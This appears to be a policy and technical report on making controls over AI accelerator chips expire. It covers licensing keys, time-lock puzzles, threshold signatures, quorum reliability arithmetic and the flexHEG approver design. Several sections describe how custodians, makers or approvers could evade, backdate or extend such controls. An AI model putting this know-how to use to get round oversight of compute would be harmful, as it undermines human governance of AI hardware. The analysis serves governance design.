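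Petrie's blocks have no circuit for calculating fingerprints. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor could do the whole check, because their design requires it to run general-purpose programs and verify signatures. But the decision to release the chip would then depend on one component, and an attacker could concentrate on it. A simpler option is for the log keepers to sign a short statement that the year's slot closed empty. Each block could check that signature itself, and outside observers could use the hash tree to check on the log keepers.

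The log keepers could end the controller's authority by refusing to publish a valid renewal, or prolong it by accepting a late one and backdating it. They could also show the public a log that contained the renewal and secretly give a favoured owner a signed version without it. Anyone who saw both signed versions would have proof of the fraud, but the owner might never reveal its version, and even if it did, its chips would already be free of the controller's authority.

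The time servers would have less power than under a fixed end date. They could not free a chip by giving a false date unless the log keepers issued a matching statement, but they could keep a lapsed mandate in force by refusing to sign. Keeping the two groups separate, and the controller out of both, would make abuse harder.

The silence problem would also return if the log keepers disbanded along with the controller, because no owner could then obtain the proof and the chips would stay locked. This is less likely than the controller's disappearance, because the designer can choose log keepers that have little in common with the controller, and they need to act only once a year.

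As a last resort, a battery-powered clock on the chip could release the chip after, say, ten years without needing any message. Owners would try to speed up the clock, but to free the chip after one year they would have to make it run ten times as fast as it should. The chip could detect that more easily than an error of a few per cent, for instance by comparing the clock with the dates on its licences. The clock would also limit how long the parliaments could keep renewing the mandate, so the designer would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

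### Microsoft's expired certificates

Microsoft's Secure Boot is a case in which an expiry date arrived on a huge number of devices already in their owners' possession. Secure Boot is a feature of PC firmware that verifies the signature on each program that loads before the operating system. It relies on *certificates*, signed records that link a public key to its holder and are valid only between two stated dates. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the hardware manufacturer typically owns the top key. Holders of the *key enrolment keys* below it can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software. Microsoft holds one of these keys, which gives it a power over PCs similar to a controller's power over chips.

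Three certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026. The certificate for its key enrolment key expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October.

PC firmware does not enforce the certificates' expiry dates. In May 2026, a user on a Microsoft forum asked about a forgotten computer switched on in December with only the old certificates. Arden White of Microsoft (2026) replied that it would still accept updates signed with them, because the firmware "does not care that the certificates have expired". Pratishtha (2025), in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*, had already told Microsoft's hardware partners that existing signatures would remain valid on devices that still trusted the 2011 certificate.

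*Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, independently supports this. It reports that the expiry date has no effect on verification, and that software signed under an expired certificate remains trusted until somebody revokes it. ESET found 11 old, vulnerable programs that Microsoft had signed. In June, Microsoft added each one to the list of forbidden software, which blocks them only on PCs that receive the new list.

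The reason is that firmware can't reliably verify the hardware clock at start-up, according to *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* by CIQ, a company that supplies Linux systems. Firmware may still compare dates with one another. In a forum thread that JamesEpp (2026) began, an unidentified participant wrote that a message replacing one of the stored lists must have a later timestamp than the last such message. If so, the timestamp works like a monotonic counter, showing the order of the messages but not today's date. JamesEpp objected that the certificates' expiry would then seem pointless. White had answered the earlier question by saying that replacing them is simply good practice in managing keys.

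The deadlines passed without a general shutdown, even though many PCs weren't ready. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported on 10 July that Microsoft had paused the certificate replacement on some machines with known faults. On some HP computers, a problem with disk encryption prevented the new certificates from installing. Microsoft said in release notes of 14 July, which Windows Latest quoted later that month, that devices without these certificates would still start.

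Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) told users in February that PCs with expired certificates would still boot normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would get no new protections for the start-up process. After the October expiry date, Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* also said that these PCs would boot normally but gradually become less secure.

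The change can stop a PC from starting because a certificate is missing, not because a date has passed. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes a computer that already uses the newly signed Windows start-up program when someone resets its firmware to factory settings. If those settings don't include the 2023 certificate, the firmware blocks the new program.

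Some of Microsoft's other expiry dates do have consequences. According to Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026), the certificates that PCs use to verify Windows Update servers expire in May or June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. Devices without replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update, although supported devices can regain it if someone manually installs the required update. Once it is running and online, Windows probably has better evidence of the date than the firmware has at start-up.

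If PC firmware had rejected expired certificates, computers without replacement certificates would have failed to start rather than become free of Microsoft's control. A certificate's expiry date determines when a signature stops being valid, but not what the device should do without a valid one. Likewise, a stop-on-silence AI chip that enforced the expiry date on its controller's certificate would reject new licences and halt. To free the chip, the designer would have to add a separate rule that removes the need for a licence.

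For Secure Boot, Microsoft enforces the expiry through its own procedures. It says an expired certificate can no longer sign new components. But the firmware doesn't check the date, so a PC that still trusts the 2011 certificates would presumably accept a new signature from anyone who had the matching private keys.

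## Signing keys that end with their term

A designer could also make the controller's private key expire, instead of relying on the chip to detect the end of the term. The signer can replace the key at the end of each period and erase the old one, or several custodians can hold parts of the key that they must keep refreshing. Cryptographers developed both techniques to limit the damage a thief could do, so they need some adaptation to restrain the key's rightful holder.

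### A new key every year

Someone who steals an ordinary signing key in the fourth year of a controller's term can sign anything with it, including messages dated to the first year. In *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, Bellare and Miner (1999) set out to prevent this backdating. The public key never changes, but each period the signer computes a new private key from the old one and then erases the old one. Reversing that computation is infeasible, so a stolen key does not reveal earlier ones.

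The scheme squares numbers *modulo n*, meaning it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, which is the product of two large secret primes. In a toy version, n is 77 (7 × 11) and the term lasts four years. The first year's key is 3, and its square, 9, is the second year's key. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the third year's key is 4 and the fourth year's is 16. Squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25, the public key that everyone already has. A controller that wanted a fifth year would need a new chain with a new public key, which existing chips would not accept. A real key contains several such numbers, and a real n is hundreds of digits long.

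A thief who breaks in during the third year gets 4, can compute 16, and can therefore sign until the term ends. Getting from 4 back to 9 requires a square root modulo n, which is as hard as factoring n. Anyone who knows the two primes can take such roots easily, so the signer must erase the primes too.

Combined with the nonces in Petrie's 2025 design, this would give the key a definite end without a clock on the chip. Once the controller has erased the last key in the chain, nobody can answer a new nonce. For yearly keys, the manufacturer could get the same result more simply by wiring five ordinary public keys into the chip, about 160 bytes in all, and relying on the controller to erase one private key each December. Weekly keys over five years would need about 260 public keys, so a single permanent public key would be more convenient. But using a single key would require a different verification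 circuit in the security blocks from the one whose size Petrie estimated.

### Custodians who refresh their shares

*Secret sharing* divides a key so that no one person holds it. Suppose three custodians share the secret 5, and any two should be able to recover it. Working modulo 17, a dealer picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives custodian number x the share 5 + 3x. The shares are 8, 11 and 14. Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 16 − 11 = 5. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is consistent with it.

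The custodians don't have to assemble the key to sign with it. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, describes a network that uses the BLS scheme, in which each member signs with its own share and anyone can combine the results. If a signature were the key multiplied by a number representing the message, say 6, the full signature would be 5 × 6 = 30, or 13 modulo 17. Custodian 1 would produce 8 × 6 = 48, or 14, and custodian 2 would produce 11 × 6 = 66, or 15. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 13 again. The real scheme replaces ordinary multiplication with operations on an elliptic curve, so a partial signature doesn't reveal the share used to make it. The members also create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

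A patient thief could still steal one share this year and another next year. *Proactive secret sharing*, which cryptographers proposed in 1995, defeats this by changing the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. The custodians jointly choose a new random multiplier, say 4, and custodian x adds 4x to its share:

| Custodian | Old share | Added | New share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
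| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

The new shares of custodians 1 and 2 still give the secret, since 24 − 2 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. A thief who stole custodian 1's old share, 8, before the refresh and custodian 2's new share, 2, after it would calculate 16 − 2 = 14, which is wrong. To learn the key, the thief must rob enough custodians within a single period. The 1995 design also lets custodians detect a damaged share and restore the correct one.

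A small change in the rules would turn the refresh into an expiry. Suppose that every custodian must erase its old share at midnight on 31 December, whether or not it has a new one. If custodians 1 and 2 carry out the refresh, the key survives. If only custodian 1 attends, the other two erase their shares, 11 and 14, and receive no new ones. The one remaining share is consistent with all 17 possible secrets, so the key cannot be recovered. The key therefore lasts only while enough custodians take part each year, and how many should be enough is a question about the quorum. The same rule could destroy the key by accident if a war or a network failure kept two custodians away that night, which standard refresh protocols are designed to avoid.

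The rule also works only if the custodians really erase their old shares. If custodians 1 and 2 secretly keep 8 and 11, they can reconstruct the key, 5, in any later year, and the chips will accept their signatures because the public key has not changed.

### A copy that nobody can rule out

Nobody can prove that no copy of a key exists. A typical private key for elliptic-curve signatures is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a card. Observers at a deletion ceremony can watch staff wipe every device in the room, but they can't tell whether somebody copied the key years earlier. A new signature would prove that a copy had survived, but someone could keep a copy for years without using it.

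Sensible precautions against losing a key make its destruction harder to verify. Petrie advises a controller to store several encrypted backups in different places and to use *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. The controller would later have to destroy every backup, and outsiders would have only its word for how many there were. Shared custody helps, because a copy of the key must then include shares from a full quorum. With three custodians and a quorum of two, any two can destroy the key by erasing their shares, provided that nobody copied those shares or assembled the key earlier.

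*Proofs of erasure* test whether a single device still holds a key. An inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data and asks the device for a fingerprint of that data. A device that had kept 32 bytes aside for the key would be missing 32 bytes of the data and couldn't reliably calculate the fingerprint. The test works only if the inspector knows the true size of the memory and the device gets no outside help. Passing it is good evidence that the key is no longer on that device, but copies could still exist elsewhere.

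*Quantum certified deletion* provides a stronger guarantee for a narrower case. The sender encodes an encrypted message in quantum particles. The recipient can destroy the message by measuring the particles in a particular way, which also produces a certificate. A valid certificate proves that the recipient can no longer read the message, even if someone later supplies the decryption key. This works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But a controller's signing key is ordinary data, which its holder can read and copy before any ceremony begins. Theorists have proposed signing keys made of quantum states, but a controller would have to preserve such a key undisturbed for years, far longer than any known quantum memory can.

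### Chips that outlive their key

If the controller destroys every copy of its licensing key on the last day of its term, as promised, each chip will soon use up its allowance and stop working, because its circuits still require a licence and nobody can sign one. Petrie lists the permanent destruction of all licensing keys as an attack that would permanently disable the chips. Erasing the key would free the chips only if they were designed to run until they received a signed order to stop, and Petrie rejects that design.

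A key that expires on schedule is more useful for renewing the controller's mandate than for signing licences. Suppose the parliaments share a separate renewal key, and the chips release themselves from control when the year's slot in a public log closes without a renewal. If too few parliaments refresh their shares of the key, no renewal can appear in the log, and the owners get the proof they need to release their chips. Losing the renewal key would then end the controller's power instead of freezing the chips. The licensing key would have to remain usable until the owners had presented their proof.

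Chips without such a log need a release that doesn't depend on the licensing key surviving. The controller could sign a release message at the start of its term and lock it until the end date. Petrie's blocks, as designed, would reject this message because a licence must be issued for the block's current nonce. Each block would need a rule for accepting one fixed message, and a one-time fuse to record that it had been accepted. If the same message worked on every chip, an early leak would release every chip. A separate message for each batch would limit the damage. Nobody can recall a locked message after publication, so this method suits a term that cannot be renewed. For a renewable term, the lock would need to last until the latest date that renewals could reach.

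### Locking the release in a puzzle

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, describe two ways to lock a message until a future date. One of the uses they suggest is a limit on government: officials could obtain the keys to people's encrypted messages, but only after a delay of, say, a year. Their first method is a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that takes a computer roughly a chosen length of time. Applied to the release message, it would have four steps:

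1. The controller multiplies two large secret primes to get n and decides on t, the number of squarings that the puzzle should require.
2. It encrypts the release message with a random key. It then hides that key by adding to it the result of squaring a starting number t times modulo n.
3. It publishes the encrypted message, the hidden key, the starting number, n and t, and erases the primes and the random key.
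4. A solver squares the starting number t times, subtracts the result from the hidden key, and uses the recovered key to decrypt the message.

The controller can prepare the puzzle quickly because it knows the primes. With n = 77 again, a starting number of 2 and t = 10, the solver calculates 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. These ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 1,024 (2¹⁰). Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can subtract one from each prime and multiply the results to get 60. They can then replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Without the primes, no known method is faster than doing the squarings in order. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a data centre full of AI chips would have little advantage over one fast processor.

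The delay depends on someone running a computer continuously until the puzzle is solved. Rivest and colleagues point out that if nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for five years, the answer arrives about fifteen years after the puzzle's creation. They thought the method best for delays of less than about a month. However, owners who wanted to be free of a controller would have a strong reason to start on the first day, and only one of them would need to finish, since that owner could publish the message for everyone.

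### The 35-year puzzle that took 20

Rivest tried a much longer delay in April 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary. The laboratory sealed a time capsule to be opened when somebody solved his puzzle, LCS35, which he meant to last about 35 years. According to Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings a second, and assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. This came to about 80 trillion squarings over 35 years. They would have taken more than 800 years at the 1999 speed, so the estimate depended almost entirely on his forecast of progress in hardware.

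Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, puts Fabrot's computing time at three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives three and a half years. By Rivest's figure, Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, more than ten times what the forecast implied for 2019. Better software may explain part of the difference, since the 1999 estimate used the programming language Java. A second team finished on 10 May after two months, using an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular task. It averaged about 15 million squarings a second, nearly 20 times Fabrot's speed.

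The gap between the two solvers is a bigger problem for a release message than the faulty forecast. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues expected solving time to be reasonably controllable, because the hardware individuals could buy was within a small constant factor of what intelligence agencies had. A five-year lock designed around Fabrot's program would have held the FPGA team for about three months. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips under a controller's authority could easily afford special hardware. If the designer had instead set the lock to last five years on the FPGA, Fabrot's program would have needed nearly a century to open it, and a faster machine might still have appeared in the second year. Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which MIT CSAIL expects to last at least until 2034.

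Anyone who kept or stole the primes could open the release message immediately, as could anyone who managed to factor n, perhaps with a large quantum computer. The controller again can't prove that it erased the primes, but a leak here would end its power early instead of prolonging it. If the controller had put a genuine release message in the puzzle, nobody could prevent the release once enough people had copies.

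### Locking the release with a quorum

The other method that Rivest and colleagues describe relies on trusted agents, each of which publishes a previously secret value at regular times, such as every hour. The user locks a message so that anyone can open it once a chosen number of agents have published their values for a given time. The timing is then exact, and nobody has to run a computer for years.

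The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that use software called drand to publish random numbers, already operates a network of this kind. At fixed intervals, its members jointly sign the current round number with the BLS scheme. Gailly and colleagues realised that this signature can also serve as a decryption key. Anyone can use the network's public key to encrypt a message to a future round, and nobody should be able to read it until the members sign that round. On the network launched on 1 March 2023 (drand, 2023), each round takes three seconds, so a release message for 1 January 2032 would be locked to roughly round 93 million.

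In March 2023 the League had more than 21 computers, run by 18 organisations, and a signature needed more than half of them. Gailly and colleagues counted 23 computers when they wrote, and reported that the network had not missed a round since 2020. That record is encouraging, but it was reported by people who helped build the network and was shorter than a five-year term.

With 23 computers and a quorum of 12, the operators of any 12 could open the release message early by signing the number of round 93 million today. Former members may also be able to do this. According to drand, the League redistributes its shares when a member joins but keeps the same public key. If 12 members from an earlier period had kept their old shares, they could still reconstruct the secret, just as custodians 1 and 2 could with 8 and 11.

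Twelve operators could also prevent the release by refusing to sign, since the other 11 would be too few. They don't know which messages are locked to a round, so they could block this one only by withholding the whole round from all the network's users, who would notice at once. The League might also close or replace the network before 2032, in which case nobody could ever open the message.

The League's signature on the right round is itself evidence that the date has arrived. If manufacturers wired the network's public key into the chips, as they could with the keys of time servers, the signature could free the chips directly, without a locked message. Encryption is more useful when the chips contain only the controller's key, or when the designer wants to choose the network after the chips have shipped. However, an observer can't tell whether the locked file contains a real message or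 junk, a risk that checking the date directly avoids. Rivest and colleagues admit that their own agents have this problem, and consider a mathematical proof of the file's contents possible in principle but difficult. An independent body could instead watch the controller sign and lock the message, though anyone who saw the signature could leak it.

A designer could publish the message in two forms, one locked to the network for five years and another in a much longer puzzle in case the network disappears. The message would be readable as soon as either lock opened, so a solver with unexpectedly fast hardware could still free the chips too soon. With either form, the controller should keep its licensing key until the release has worked on real chips. If it erased the key first and the message turned out to be unusable, the chips would stay locked permanently. After a genuine release, a leftover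 copy of the key would do little harm.

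## Renewal that needs several parties

Splitting a key among several custodians protects it from thieves, but the size of the quorum also decides who benefits from an expiry. If any t of n key holders can renew, then n − t + 1 of them can block renewal by refusing to sign, since only t − 1 willing signers remain. With three key holders, one can block renewal if all three signatures are required, but two must refuse if only two signatures are required. The number needed to renew and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, so making renewal harder makes blocking it easier, and only adding key holders can raise both numbers.

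Under permission expiry, chips stop when renewal is refused. Buterin's proposal requires all three bodies to sign, so any one of them could shut down the world's industrial AI hardware within a week, whatever the other two think. Under authority expiry, a refusal ends the controller's power over the chips. If the controller's yearly mandate needed all three signatures, any one body could free every chip at the next deadline. Requiring unanimity therefore gives the most power to a body that wants the chips stopped under permission expiry, and to one that wants them free of control under authority expiry.

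Requiring all three signatures also strengthens Buterin's condition that one of the bodies have no military ties, because that body can then impose a pause alone by refusing to sign. If two signatures were enough, the other two bodies could keep signing without it.

### Missing a week by accident

Suppose each of three bodies independently delivers 99.9% of its weekly signatures, missing about one week in 19 years. All three sign in a given week with probability 0.999³, or 99.7%. They all sign every week for 52 weeks with probability 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 86%, so the chips have a 14% chance of stopping at least once in a year. Over five years, that chance rises to 54%.

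If any two signatures are enough, the chips stop only when two bodies fail in the same week. The probability is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, each week, and about 0.016% a year.

| Quorum | Signatures to renew | Refusals to block | Chance of a missed week in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.016% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.00005% |

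The 99.9% is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If each body managed only 99%, the yearly chance of a stoppage would be 79% for three of three and 1.5% for two of three.

A lower threshold gives an attacker fewer parties to capture or coerce. Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 5% chance of falling under someone else's control during a term. The chance of losing all three is about 1 in 8,000, while the chance of losing at least two is about 1 in 140. If any two can approve a renewal, whoever controlled two could license chips during a pause or renew a mandate that ought to lapse. Requiring all three makes sabotage easier, because a saboteur needs only one body to block renewal, and the chance of losing at least one is 14%.

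### Signers that fail together

These figures multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the signers fail independently. If all three bodies bought the same signing device, one faulty software update could prevent them all from signing for a week. If such a shared failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance each week, it would stop the chips in about 0.5% of years under any quorum. That is more than 30 times the 0.016% calculated for a two-of-three quorum, so a designer who has already lowered the threshold would gain more from giving the signers different equipment than from lowering the threshold again.

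Political independence is harder to arrange. If renewal requires two of three signatures and two of the signers answer to the same government, that government could renew the mandate by itself. Choosing signers from rival blocs would prevent this, but rivals are more likely to refuse each other's requests, and a war between them could end their cooperation.

### Time to repair a missed renewal

A *grace period* keeps one missed signature from stopping the chips. If each weekly signature kept a chip running for two weeks, the chips would stop only after two missed weeks in a row. If three parties must all sign and each does so in 99.9% of weeks, this cuts the yearly chance of a stoppage from 14% to about 0.05%, without making forgery easier. The calculation assumes that one missed week doesn't make the next more likely, which is true of a brief network fault but not of a lost key. A pause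 would also take up to two weeks to stop the chips, and the extra week would not protect against a body that refused to sign.

Accidental lapses of the mandate are rarer, because it needs renewing only once a year. They are harder to reverse, though, because a blown release fuse frees the chip permanently. If each party is 99.9% reliable, a three-of-three mandate would lapse by accident in about 0.3% of years.

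A one-month grace period after the deadline would give the controller a month of power that nobody had approved, and the signers might come to treat the later date as the real one. It would be better to open the public log's slot for the coming year three months before that slot closes, so that the signers could retry a failed signature without lengthening the current term. Slots shouldn't open much earlier, or one sympathetic set of parliaments could renew the mandate for decades at once.

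### Separate quorums for licences and the mandate

A missed licence and a missed mandate have opposite effects, so there is no reason to give them the same quorum. A designer might let any two of three international bodies sign the weekly licences but require four of five parliaments to renew the mandate. The chips would keep running if one licensing body failed, and pausing them would require two bodies to refuse to sign. Two parliaments could end the controller's power by refusing to renew the mandate. An attacker who captured two licensing bodies could keep chips running during a pause but couldn't renew the mandate.

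The licensing bodies could still threaten to stop the chips unless the parliaments renewed the mandate. But the threat would work only until the deadline if owners could then free their chips without the licensing bodies' help. If the same bodies held both keys, they could keep control without threatening anyone.

Four of five is a high threshold. A designer would choose a lower one if they feared a lapse during a dangerous period more than they feared a permanent controller. The arithmetic doesn't show which outcome is worse.

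### Who could change the rules on flexHEG chips

Most proposals for hardware controls give little detail on who should hold the keys. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which include a kill switch or offline licensing. It assesses the technical mechanisms but not the institutions that would run them. Petrie recommends a quorum for the 2025 off-switch as a defence against key theft, but treats how to decide on authorisations as out of scope.

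The reports on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEGs), systems built around the guarantee processor described earlier, go furthest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that all *approvers* should have to sign every change to the rules the processor enforces. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs whose public keys are put into the processor during assembly. Each update would also expire after a set period, for example three months, measured by a clock on the device. A chip without a newer update by then would lock down, unless some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, had extended the old one.

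The approvers keep their authority after the rules and the chip's permission to run expire, because the update process has no date after which chips stop needing their signatures. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who approves later ones, so the approvers could deliberately give up this power. But they would have to sign that update, and if they do nothing, the chips stay locked.

Aarne and Petrie see the persistence of the rules as an advantage. No state could abandon the agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A militarily strong state that was falling behind in AI might otherwise feel pressure to use its strength before losing it, but a lasting say over AI could reassure it. This is a serious argument against authority expiry, because the reassurance would be much weaker if a missed renewal could end that state's say.

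Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring unanimity lets the approver most tolerant of risk set the pace for everyone, and that each additional approver slows agreement on new rules. They would therefore keep the group small and let the smaller states share one seat as a bloc.

Their main alternative is a vote that passes with k of n votes, with some states holding several. They expect major states to resist unless they have enough votes to block a change, because a coalition could slow a type of chip used mainly by one country, or pressure the leading developer to share its technology. They say blocking takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. If five of seven votes pass a rule, a state with two votes can't stop the other five. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a set range.

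### Keeping old rules alive

The smaller quorum for extensions is meant to stop any single approver from using its signature as leverage. Without it, an approver could demand concessions by threatening not to sign the next update, which would make every chip lock down. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would have even more to gain, since its refusal would disable only the other parties' chips.

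But if one signature is enough to extend the existing rules, a single approver can avoid an update. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after alarming new evidence, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Those chips would keep running under the old rules, with no way to detect that a newer update exists. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, two could then jointly refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

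Aarne and Petrie offer two technical remedies. Chips could prove to outsiders which version they are running, though a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not produce two that conflict. They leave the details of the second remedy to further research. It would have to cover every copy of the key, and they think that proving an update was *not* signed would probably require evidence from all the devices holding it.

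An approver could also lose its key. Under the 2025 scheme, if the loss were permanent, nobody could change the rules again, even to replace that approver, but a majority of the others could keep extending the old rules indefinitely. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists stolen and deleted keys among its open questions.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only with the consent of every major party. They think this would be most workable if the veto covered chips used for research but not those running existing services.

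### A minimum that the approvers can't remove

The 2024 report warned that forced updates could become a ratchet towards ever more intrusive rules. One of its remedies was to let every chip return permanently to a *baseline ruleset*, which might limit only how many chips can work together. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

This is the closest the flexHEG reports come to letting chips keep running when nobody signs. If the approvers stopped signing, chips could still work in small clusters, so the approvers would have less power, though still some. A lapse would also do less damage, and Aarne and Petrie think a sufficiently generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary. They doubt, however, that major states would accept being locked out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions. They add that nobody could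 patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. Its level is also hard to choose, because a more generous baseline protects owners better but leaves less to govern.

Another option is to allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. The designer could do this by leaving out forced updates, because owners would then install only the changes that benefited them. Approvers could no longer tighten the rules, but they also couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger or force anyone to fix a flaw. The original restrictions would last forever if nobody agreed to loosen them.

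### Trust between rival states

The flexHEG reports start from the problem that there is no inspector all the major powers would trust. An open design that everyone can audit is meant to replace the inspector. But people could distrust the design too, and Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

One proposal for states that can't agree on a processor is to fit two, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This is a two-of-two quorum in hardware, so a fault in either processor stops the chip. The 2024 report raised the possibility of three processors that decide by majority vote, which would tolerate a single fault.

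Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to examine whether rivals would keep to an agreement. They value continued cooperation at 1, and both losing an AI race and a catastrophe at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to defect would win if there were no catastrophe. Defecting pays only if W × (1 − d) × p is greater than 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, p would have to exceed 74%, which they think unlikely if others detect cheating quickly. With W at 2 and the same d, the threshold falls to 56%. They concede that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction, which makes defection somewhat more tempting than the model implies.

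Rules enforced by the chips could raise p. A state that found a flaw might free its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed bound. Under unanimity, it could then veto any change that would release its rivals' chips. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report on compliance would probably be more stable, if reporting is enough to control the risk.

Authority expiry could limit the damage here, although the reports don't suggest it. If the approvers' mandate needed unanimous renewal each year, the states still bound could refuse to renew it and free their chips at the next deadline. They would have to know that a rival had cheated, and they might then have to wait most of a year. But the party best placed to abuse a veto over new rules could not stop the old ones from expiring.

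### Objections about government control

The 2024 report responds to the fear of state surveillance by limiting flexHEGs to powerful data-centre chips and by arguing that governments could get similar control without them. For example, a government could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy such chips and require those companies to monitor their customers. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip's user would always know what they were being asked to verify and could refuse, and that states would impose some form of oversight anyway if they came to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons.

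These replies are more convincing about how much control governments would gain than about how long they would keep it. Petrie and colleagues propose restricting what the approvers can do through the quorum, the baseline, and legal and perhaps constitutional limits on the rules. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie would go further and accept a signature from any one of several major states, so disabling an owner's chips would effectively require all of them to agree. This would give good protection to an owner with at least one friendly government, but it would be a poor basis for Buterin's pause, because a single dissenting state could keep every chip in the world running by issuing the common weekly signature.

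## Who could extend or rebuild an expired power

In general, an expiry binds only those who cannot change the layer beneath it. A controller that holds only a licensing key can't get past an end date written into firmware, but the chip maker can, because its signing key lets it replace the firmware. An end date built into the chip's circuits depends on the factory that manufactures them. The same applies to software. A program's emergency brake may have expired, but the people who run the blockchain beneath the program can still halt the whole chain, as Berachain's operators did in 2025.

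Suppose the controller's authority over every AI chip ends on 1 January 2032, and each chip then stops needing licences. Several parties might want that authority to last longer.

### The quorum and custodians who kept copies

Once a chip has blown its release fuse, the licensing quorum can do nothing to it, because the chip no longer checks licences. Before the deadline, however, the quorum could move the end date to 2042 with a valid set of signatures if it can amend that date, as the flexHEG approvers can amend other rules. Owners would probably notice, since they would have to install the update, but they would have no technical grounds for objecting. The designer could prevent this by putting the date where no signature can change it, or by letting the quorum move it only earlier.

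Nobody can prove that former custodians kept no copy of a key, but a copied licensing key has no effect on a chip that has already been released. Someone with a copied renewal key could extend the mandate only by adding an entry to the public log, where everyone would see it.

A copy of the key is more dangerous if the chips still need licences and the plan was only to destroy the key. Former custodians with a copy could then keep granting and refusing licences. Owners might not report this, because their chips would stop without the licences. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key exposes only one batch. This would also limit what a former custodian could control with one copied key, but it would create more keys whose destruction outsiders couldn't confirm.

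### The maker's firmware signing key

If the end date is in firmware, the chip maker could write a new version with a later date, sign it and offer it to every owner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept for licensing would take about three months to develop, and a sturdier version about six months. Changing one date in finished code would take far less time.

The maker would still have to get the new version onto chips in other people's data centres, and an owner about to be free of the controller would not want to install it. But Petrie's plan for introducing licensing on chips already sold includes several ways to persuade reluctant owners. A government could order the update, or make it a condition of favourable treatment under export rules when the owner next buys chips. The maker could also make the warranty depend on it. All of these would work equally well for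 an extension. The maker could also combine the later date with a fix for a serious security flaw, and rollback protection would then stop owners from returning to the version with the original date.

The maker might also keep the lock for its own reasons. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use such mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who train AI on cheaper chips sold for gaming. After the regulator's authority expired, the owner would then need the maker's permission instead. Petrie recommends that chip makers not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. A maker with sole control of the firmware could ignore that recommendation once the regulator was gone.

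Outsiders would have a good chance of discovering an extension sent to every customer, especially if the maker published the source code. A special version for one customer would be easier to hide. The chip could prevent both by requiring a second signature, from an organisation independent of the maker, on any firmware that affects the release.

### What a hardwired key leaves open

Petrie's 2025 design fixes the controller's public key in the circuit, so a new body that took over with its own key would have no power over the old chips.

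The old controller could still give its private key to the new body, or a government could seize the key, and the chip couldn't detect the change. The wiring also sets no end date, so the designer would need to add a release rule to the circuit.

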